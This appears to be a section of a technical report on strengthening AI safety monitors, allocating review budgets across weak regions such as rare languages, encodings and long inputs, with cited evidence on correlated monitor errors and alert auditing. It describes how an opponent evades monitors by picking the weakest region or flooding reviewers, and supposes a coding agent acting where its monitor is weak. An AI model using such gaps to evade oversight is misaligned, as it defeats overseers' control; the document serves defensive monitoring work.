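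When running every backup on every case is too expensive, the operator can choose one at random. MacQueen and Wright (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, studied this for a company choosing among 86 antivirus tools, none of which detected more than 84% of the attacks in their data. The defender's expected loss combined the severity of undetected attacks with a penalty for false positives. The best fixed tool gave a loss of 3.53 and the best fixed set of four gave 2.59. Choosing a single tool at random, with the right probabilities, gave 2.34, because attackers could no longer aim at one tool's known gaps. When the choice was random, running more than two tools at once gave almost no extra benefit. These figures depend on severity scores and about 3,500 usable malware samples, so we can't infer from them how much randomising would help with AI monitors.

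### Measuring the overlap

The operator measures the overlap by running both monitors on the same harmful cases in each region and counting the cases that both miss. MacQueen and Wright did the same with sets of antivirus tools, because multiplying the tools' separate miss rates would have assumed that their misses were independent. They cite earlier research in which six tools gave nearly identical labels to 98% of the files.

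The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases the main monitor misses. If it misses 60 of 200 in region D and the backup misses 24 of those 60, the 95% confidence interval for the backup's miss rate on those cases is about 29% to 53%. In region B (other widely used languages), the main monitor would miss only about eight of 200, too few to estimate the backup's miss rate with much precision.

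Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against testing each monitor with cases adapted to it. Such tests show whether the same kinds of harm can pass each monitor, but not whether any single input can pass both. Measuring what an opponent would achieve against the combined system requires a separate test, even if the monitors have been tested on shared inputs.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that two monitors share a flaw, because some cases may be hard for any monitor. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments with seven safeguards, two runs of the same test against an unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. The joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause of the correlation, but if the cases are hard for every monitor, replacing the backup may achieve little.

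The false alarm rate also needs to be measured on the combined system. Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate measurements of the seven safeguards to estimate that together they would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones may therefore leave errors that overlap more.

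Other researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The test was unusually difficult, because people also disagree about many of these items. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones on its main data and 2.9 on a safety data set.

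Using different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the average correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. If monitors' misses in region D were correlated to the same degree, adding the backup would leave a joint miss rate of 24% with the same family and 20% with a different one, instead of the 12% expected if misses were independent. These percentages are only a rough guide, because none of these studies measured misses on harmful inputs region by region. Individual pairs also vary widely, so the operator has to test the actual pair. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models.

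The monitored model may also resemble the monitor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This is a reason to use at least one monitor from a different model family than the monitored model.

A majority vote among monitors would discard a correct warning from the only monitor that can read a rare language. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Flagging a case when any monitor flags it would keep the correct warning, but would also keep every monitor's false alarms.

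Giving monitors different evidence may reduce the overlap in their failures more than choosing different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small monitors on payment approvals, one for each pairing of four model families with three separate records. False evidence that led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment affected only monitors that read the same record. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. No rule for combining the twelve monitors withstood every attack in the study, but adding a simple program that compared the payment's details with the records made such a rule possible. The approach needs independent records, which free-form conversations usually lack.

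### Choosing which alerts to investigate

Many monitors only raise an alert and let the action stand unless an investigator steps in. In a region with miss rate *m* and coverage *c*, where investigators read a share *d* of the alerts, harm then gets through with probability

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

In region C, where the miss rate is 15%, reading a third of the alerts and none of the passed cases would let 72% of harm through. The opponent could succeed even when the monitor catches it, by setting off a type of alert that investigators seldom reach.

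In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff access patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. In their game, the auditor randomizes the order in which to work through the alert types and sets a maximum budget for each type. Employees who might snoop know this policy but not the day's order, and each either picks the record with the highest expected gain or doesn't snoop. The chance of catching a violation is the average share of alerts of its type that the auditor reaches, so harmless alerts of the same type make it less likely to be caught.

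The main test used 28 workdays of hospital records. Seven alert types, such as an employee and a patient sharing an address, produced about 420 alerts a day. Yan and colleagues simulated 50 employees who could each open any of 50 patients' records, with budgets of 10 to 100 audits. They compared their policy with a random order, random budget limits and a fixed order that began with the most damaging violations. Their policy did best, and the fixed order did very poorly because employees could predict it. At 90 audits or more, the auditor's loss under their policy fell to zero because employees no longer stood to gain from snooping. A test on 1,000 credit applications gave similar results.

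The zero depends on penalties that Yan and colleagues chose. A one-in-four chance of an audit may deter an employee who fears dismissal, but it may not deter a user with disposable accounts, and nobody knows what would deter an AI model. Without deterrence, reading a quarter of the alerts catches about a quarter of the flagged harm.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker and a defender who both adapt over time. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting and knows the defender's policy. One neural network learns the attacker's best response to the defender's current mix of policies, and another learns the defender's best response to the attacker's mix. The procedure then adds both responses to the game and solves it again.

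In the first test, a network intrusion detector raised about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, but the defender could investigate only around 1,000. The learned policy reduced the defender's loss by about 50% compared with dividing the budget equally among alert types. Following the detector's built-in priorities did worse than the equal division. In the second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, including Yan and colleagues' method. That method plans for one period at a time and sometimes did worse than an equal division.

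The advantage was smaller against less capable attackers. In the fraud test, Yan and colleagues' method did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy when the attacker chose the most damaging attacks. Both studies simulated the attackers, and Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alerts from ten computers by 100 to imitate a larger network. In both studies, a fixed priority list was a poor defence, but the results don't show how much a game-based order would help with AI alerts.

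If harmless traffic almost never sets off a certain type of alert, investigators should read every alert of that type. They then have to choose only among alerts of the types that produce many false alarms. This is one of Tong and colleagues' simplifications, and an operator can use it without solving any game.

### When false alarms use up the budget

If the monitor flags 60% of harmless requests in region C, the region's 3,000 daily requests produce 1,800 alerts. The operator could block every flagged request without review, but then most harmless users of rare languages would get no service. Releasing the flagged requests that nobody has time to review would let the opponent exploit the region. Holding each flagged request until someone has reviewed it avoids both problems but requires 1,800 reviews a day.

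Only 200 of the 2,000 reviews then remain for cases the monitor passed. They are best used in region D, where they cover a tenth of the requests and lower the opponent's chance from 30% to 27%. Without the alerts, the same 2,000 reviews would have lowered the opponent's best chance to 12.6%. The false alarms in region C leave its own miss rate at 15%, but they raise the opponent's best chance by leaving few reviews for D.

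A backup monitor can help by rechecking the alerts. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alarms in region C and wrongly dismisses 5% of the harmful cases. The alerts fall to 180, the miss rate in C rises from 15% to about 19%, and allocating the remaining 1,820 reviews optimally lowers the opponent's best chance to 15.2%. This works only if the two monitors' false alarms mostly differ. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models looking for signs of attacks in computer records produced 37 distinct false positives, and only one came from more than one model. The sample is small, but it suggests that false alarms can overlap much less than the wrong answers in the studies of judges.

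An opponent could also keep reviewers busy by sending many harmless requests that set off alerts. Limiting the number of reviews each region's alerts can use, like the budget limits in Yan and colleagues' game, would protect the other regions. Requests whose alerts exceed the limit should stay blocked, because otherwise the flood would let harmful requests through in region C itself.

### Setting a threshold for each region

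The operator could also raise the monitor's threshold in region C alone, accepting more misses there in return for fewer alerts. The table shows four possible thresholds with invented error rates. In each case, reviewers read all the alerts from C, and the remaining reviews follow the minimax allocation.

| False-alarm rate in C | Miss rate in C | Alerts | Reviews left | Opponent's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
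| 60% | 15% | 1,800 | 200 | 27.0% |
| 30% | 20% | 900 | 1,100 | 18.0% |
| 10% | 25% | 300 | 1,700 | 17.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 60 | 1,940 | 21.4% |

Raising the miss rate in region C from 15% to 25% makes the system safer, because the 1,500 reviews this frees are more useful elsewhere and on the cases passed in C. Raising it further to 40% makes the system less safe again.

In any region where reviewers also read passed cases, the best threshold is the one that maximizes (1 − *f*)/*m*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. Each alert uses one review but also removes one request from the passed cases that need covering, and these effects cancel in the formula for the minimax level. The values for the four thresholds are 2.7, 3.5, 3.6 and 2.5. In medical testing, the inverse of this ratio is the negative likelihood ratio, which shows how far a negative result reduces the odds of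 disease. The operator can apply the rule to each region separately, as long as the budget covers all the alerts and leaves enough reviews to level the weak regions.

The same number shows where a monitor's approval is weak evidence. For Astroware's larger classifier, it is about 67 in European languages and 4 in Thai.

Regions without reviews of passed cases need a different rule. Raising the threshold in region A (English prose) until its miss rate reached the common level would free reviews for weaker regions and so help against the opponent. It would also miss more harmful cases in region A, which has 80% of the traffic and probably most of the accidental harm. Suppose region A produces 800 alerts a day at a 1% false-alarm rate, and a higher threshold would cut them to 160 but raise the miss rate from 2% to 6%. If no other region produced alerts, the opponent's best chance of evading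 detection would fall from 15.4% to 13.1%, but the average miss rate after review would rise from 3.1% to 6.1%. The change is worthwhile only if more than about 57% of harmful cases come from opponents who find the weakest region.

Both alert studies took the detector's alerts as given, so neither tested such thresholds. To set them, an operator has to estimate both error rates in each region at several thresholds, then retest the chosen threshold on new cases.

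## Closing a weak region instead of watching it

Reviewing a weak region uses part of the budget every day the weakness lasts. An operator can instead close the region by changing the system so that an opponent no longer gains anything by acting there. The operator can convert inputs from the region into a form the monitor reads well, train the monitor on them, or refuse them.

In the running example, closing region D (encoded or structured data) leaves C (rare languages) and E (very long inputs) as the weak regions. If the operator then divides the 2,000 daily reviews between C and E, the opponent's best chance falls from 12.6% to 8%. Reaching 8% with D still open would take about 3,470 reviews a day, so closing D has the same effect as adding roughly 1,470 daily reviews.

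| Regions closed | Reviews in C | Reviews in D | Reviews in E | Opponent's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 1,158 | 368 | 12.6% |
| D | 1,400 | – | 600 | 8.0% |
| C | – | 1,429 | 571 | 8.6% |
| E | 750 | 1,250 | – | 11.3% |
| D and E | 2,000 | – | – | 5.0% |

Closing C helps almost as much as closing D, even though the monitor misses only half as much harm in C, because C takes more reviews to protect. Lowering the opponent's chance by one percentage point takes 200 reviews a day in C, compared with 67 in D and 50 in E.

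A repair doesn't have to be perfect. Once the miss rate in D falls to 8%, lowering it further doesn't reduce the opponent's best chance, because C and E then set the limit. A repair that lowers the miss rate only to 10% still brings the best chance down to 8.9%.

### Converting formats and languages

Some conversions, such as decoding text with a standard decoder, lose no information, and software can check the result by encoding it again. The operator can also give the monitored model the decoded text instead of the encoded version, so that the model and the monitor read the same thing. This takes very little computing power, but it works only for encodings the decoder recognises.

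Translation is less exact, and the monitored model usually still works from the original. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, is the best broad test of translating text before classifying it. They collected ten sets of toxic and harmless texts in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people, and compared 27 combinations of translation systems and classifiers. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

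The table gives the best AUC for each approach in eight of the languages. A classifier "from the same source" was trained on texts from the same collection as the test texts.

| Language | Direct, same source | Direct, other source | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
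| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Translation beat classifiers from other sources in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers from the same source in only three of seven, losing clearly in Russian and narrowly in Spanish. Translation will therefore probably help less in languages where an operator has good labelled data.

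Four of the 13 wins were in Indian languages where both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Both approaches also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi. All five Indian languages in the study came from one dataset, so its labels or the kind of abuse it contains may partly explain the low scores. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one approach beat guessing, losing only in Arabic.

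Picking the best combination for each language also favoured translation, because it had more combinations to choose from. When the researchers used one multilingual classifier and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

In a comparison with fixed classifiers, translation helped more in languages with plenty of text on the web and better translation systems. It may therefore help least in the rare languages where operators most need it. Amharic is an encouraging exception, but the evidence comes from a single set of about 1,500 texts.

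Translation models also sometimes refuse toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, did this, but after the researchers trained it further on translation, it translated every previously refused text in a sample that people checked. The extra training raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mainly the better-resourced ones. Operators should treat a refusal as a flag, since passing the text on unread would create a new gap.

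These tests covered toxic comments, which are a different target from harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* excludes plain insults from its classifier's task because an insult doesn't ask the model to do anything. A request for dangerous instructions may survive translation better than a slur does, but the operator would have to measure that.

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that the translator's errors carry over to the classifier. Translation can change the meaning of a text, especially in dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms. The Meta study's results are consistent with this warning, since translation did worse on the Arabic texts, which were in the Levantine dialect. Dan and colleagues add that a translator can introduce toxic content or hide it, so they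 advise against treating translation as neutral preprocessing.

If translation removes the signs of harm in a share *e* of harmful cases, and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the combined miss rate is *e* + (1 − *e*)*m*. If *e* is 6% for region C and the monitor misses 2% of harm in English, translation lowers the miss rate in C from 15% to 7.9%. All 2,000 reviews can then go to D and E, where they limit the opponent to 8.6%, the same result as closing C completely. If *e* were 14%, the miss rate in C would be 15.7%, so paying for 3,000 translations a day would make monitoring there slightly worse.

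The operator could also run the monitor on both the original and the translation and flag a request if either looks harmful. This catches some of the harm that translation hides, but it also produces the false alarms from both versions.

Translation may be unnecessary where a stronger monitor reads the original well. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translating users' requests barely affected frontier monitors, though the rest of each record was in English. But more capable monitors still do badly in some languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual safety classifiers, in eleven languages. The test cases included harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi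 written in Latin letters. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

### Splitting long inputs into overlapping windows

For long inputs, the conversion is to classify overlapping stretches of the text, or windows, as Astroware does. An input of *N* tokens, with windows of *W* tokens that advance by *S* tokens, takes

1 + (*N* − *W*) / *S*

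passes, with the fraction rounded up. For 10,000 tokens, windows of 4,096 and steps of 2,048, that is four passes.

Because the windows overlap, any harmful passage of up to *W* − *S* tokens, here 2,048, fits entirely inside at least one window. Without overlap, three windows would be enough instead of four, but a boundary between windows could split the passage into parts that each look harmless.

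Windows of 4,096 tokens may still be too large. They hold roughly 3,000 English words, and the monitors in the *LongGuard* tests missed far more in texts of about that length than in short ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives 4,096 tokens as an example window size, although its classifiers were trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens.

Smaller windows take more passes and produce more false alarms. With windows of 1,000 tokens and steps of 500, the same input takes 19 passes. If each pass has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor flags 17% of harmless inputs of this length, compared with 3.9% for four passes. An operator should test several window sizes on long documents and choose the threshold for whole documents, because a threshold that suits single short texts will flag too many long ones.

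Windows also can't reveal harm that appears only when someone reads distant parts of a document together. Summarising the document first might bring those parts together, but a summary can leave out the important detail. Reviewing some long inputs in full is therefore still useful.

### Training the monitor on the weak region

Training takes a lot of work at first, because someone has to collect or write examples and check them. After that, monitoring each request takes no more work than before.

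The examples may cover the language but not the ways people write it. Bangla, for instance, has about 250 million speakers, who often write it in Latin letters or mix it with other languages. For *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) produced each of 10,245 prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. They then trained a small classifier on each form separately and on all three together.

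The classifier sorted prompts into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, out of 100.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
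| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A classifier trained only on Bangla script scored 39 on the same prompts in Latin letters. One trained on all three forms scored 84 to 88 on each. It was trained on three times as many examples, which may explain its small gains on forms the others had also trained on, but not the rise from 39 to 84.

Existing monitors had the same weakness. IndicGuard scored evenly across languages in its developers' own test, but it missed 30% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63% in Latin letters. Some of these misses may reflect different policies, because Kabir and colleagues count offensive remarks as unsafe even when they contain no harmful request. But the prompts and labels were the same in both scripts, so policy alone doesn't explain why the miss rate more than doubled.

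The new classifier missed 1% or less of the unsafe prompts in every form, but it would probably miss more in real traffic. More than four fifths of the safe test prompts were templated product complaints, which are easy to tell apart from dangerous requests. Software produced the Latin-letter and mixed versions, and nobody checked them by hand. The results also come from a single training run. The comparison between training sets is stronger evidence than the miss rates.

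Training can transfer much better between related languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a classifier on 13 widely used languages for use in 100. To choose the 13, they translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages and ran the translations through a multilingual language model. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language, used these averages to group the languages into eight clusters, and picked one or two well-resourced languages from each.

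The larger version of the classifier had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In eleven rarer languages that were not in its training data, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese). In a separate experiment, a version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained version did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

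Training on a language from the same cluster helped more than training on one from another cluster. In six Indian languages, a Hindi-trained version averaged 86.3 and a Chinese-trained version 82.7. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained version led by less than one point. Training on both Hindi and Chinese gave the best result in each group.

An operator with no data in a rare language can therefore start with a larger related language. But translation software produced both the non-English training data and the main tests in other languages, so the classifier may have learned to handle translated text better than text originally written in those languages. On a set of naturally collected texts about local cultures, the larger version scored only 56.8. Support for 100 languages is more a design goal than a measured result, so each region needs its own test.

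Training examples have to include harmless cases as well. *HaloGuard 1.0* requires every language and every wrapper, such as a code block, an encoding or a role-play frame, to appear on both harmful and harmless examples. Otherwise the classifier could learn that a code block is itself a sign of harm. About 210,000 records in the source data carry a change of format or encoding. These records are meant to make common variants familiar, not to teach the classifier to decode every encoding, so an encoding they don't include may remain a weak region.

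Even with the rule, the classifiers flag more than half of the harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. Adding languages also made the classifier catch less harm in English with an early version of the data, in which about two thirds of the examples were translated harmless ones. Astroware therefore limited how many examples on each topic could come from each non-English language.

Instead of collecting more data, a developer can change the training method so that it concentrates on the worst group. The clinical study by Pfohl and colleagues from 2021 is an early and fairly discouraging test of this idea. They tried several approaches on five prediction tasks with hospital records:

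- training a separate model for each group of patients
- showing the model equal amounts of data from every group
- choosing the version of the model that did best on its worst group
- distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight during training to the groups where the model is doing badly.

With few exceptions, these methods did no better than ordinary training on all the data. Distributionally robust optimisation usually did worse than the simpler alternatives. The study suggests collecting more data from the weak groups, or better information about each patient.

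The later work on monitors is consistent with that advice. Adding examples in the missing written form greatly improved the Bangla classifier, with no special method for the worst group. But neither Kabir and colleagues nor Bansal and Mishra tested such methods, so this isn't a direct comparison. The methods may still help when a region already has plenty of examples but training gives them little weight. Pfohl and colleagues also note that their datasets were large, and that the methods might show benefits on smaller or more unequal ones.

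### Refusing a region

Refusal is quick and needs no training data, but it mostly affects harmless users. Suppose the example service refuses all 3,000 daily requests in rare languages, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. It turns away 2,997 harmless requests to stop three harmful ones. The monitor would have caught most of those three anyway, so without any reviews, refusal prevents an extra 0.45 harmful requests a day, or one for every 6,660 harmless requests it blocks. A deliberate opponent who also writes English can switch languages with almost no disadvantage, but people who write only the refused language can no longer use the service.

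In the allocation table, refusing region C is nearly as good as closing D, with a best chance of 8.6% compared with 8.0%. Those figures leave out the effect on users, who can't change their first language the way a program can change its output format. Software that identifies languages also makes mistakes, especially on short messages, so the service would turn away some speakers of languages it meant to accept.

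Lowering the monitor's threshold until it flags nearly everything in a language is effectively refusing that language without saying so. Sabadin and colleagues argue that without data to separate harm from ordinary speech in a language, making a monitor more sensitive silences more of the language's speakers, while making it less sensitive leaves them less protected. They also warn that if developers report only false alarms, the language the system reads worst can look the most fairly treated, because a monitor that recognises little in it may also flag little.

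The lack of protection has had serious consequences on social media. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, that found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases involved content moderation rather than AI monitors, but they show why serving a language without adequate protection is not a safe alternative to refusing it. Refusal also makes the monitor harder to improve later, because the service stops receiving the everyday messages that show what harmless use looks like.

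A narrow restriction on a machine-readable format is easier to justify if the format's legitimate users can send the same content another way. A developer whose program sends encoded text can usually change it to send plain text, and an error message can explain how. The restriction should name particular encodings, because Region D also contains source code and ordinary structured data, and refusing all of it would block much of the service's useful work.

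Refusing requests from a very small region saves few reviews. If only 100 requests a day use some rare encoding, reviewers can read all of them using 5% of the review budget. Refusal makes more sense when reviewers can't interpret the format either, or when an opponent could overwhelm them with harmless traffic in that format.

The operator has more freedom with the monitored model's own outputs. An internal coding agent can write its commands in a single format without any customer losing access. Requiring JSON would also mean fewer false alarms to review from the specialised monitors that raise far more of them on shell commands than on JSON. The operator has to block actions in any other format, because the agent could ignore an instruction that isn't enforced and still act where the monitor is weak.

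A service could also restrict a weak region without refusing every request in it. For example, it could answer questions in a rare language but require a reviewer's confirmation before an agent deletes files or sends money in response to a request in that language. Speakers would keep most of the service, and reviewers would read far fewer cases than if they covered the whole region.

### Measuring and allocating again

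If an opponent can choose which region to attack, closing one helps only after the operator moves its reviews to other regions. If the service closes D but keeps 474 reviews in C and 368 in E, the opponent still succeeds 12.6% of the time in either region. The improvement to 8% comes from using D's 1,158 reviews elsewhere.

Legitimate traffic may move as well. If half of the 2,000 requests from region D are resubmitted as very long documents, region E doubles to 2,000 requests a day. The best allocation is then 1,000 reviews each for C and E, and the opponent's best chance is 10% instead of 8%. The operator should wait for the new traffic pattern to settle, then recalculate the split.

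After training, the operator needs to retest every region, because the early HaloGuard data showed that adding languages can weaken a monitor in English. If the operator uses a converter, the test cases should go through it in their original form, because testing on clean English translations would miss the converter's mistakes.

A closed region should also stay on the list. If the software that enforces a refusal fails to recognise 5% of encoded inputs, those inputs still reach the monitor, which misses 30% of the harm in them. If harmful encoded requests were chosen at random, only 1.5% would get through, but an opponent who learned which inputs the software overlooks could get 30% through. Planting a few test cases in the closed region each day would show whether the software is still working.
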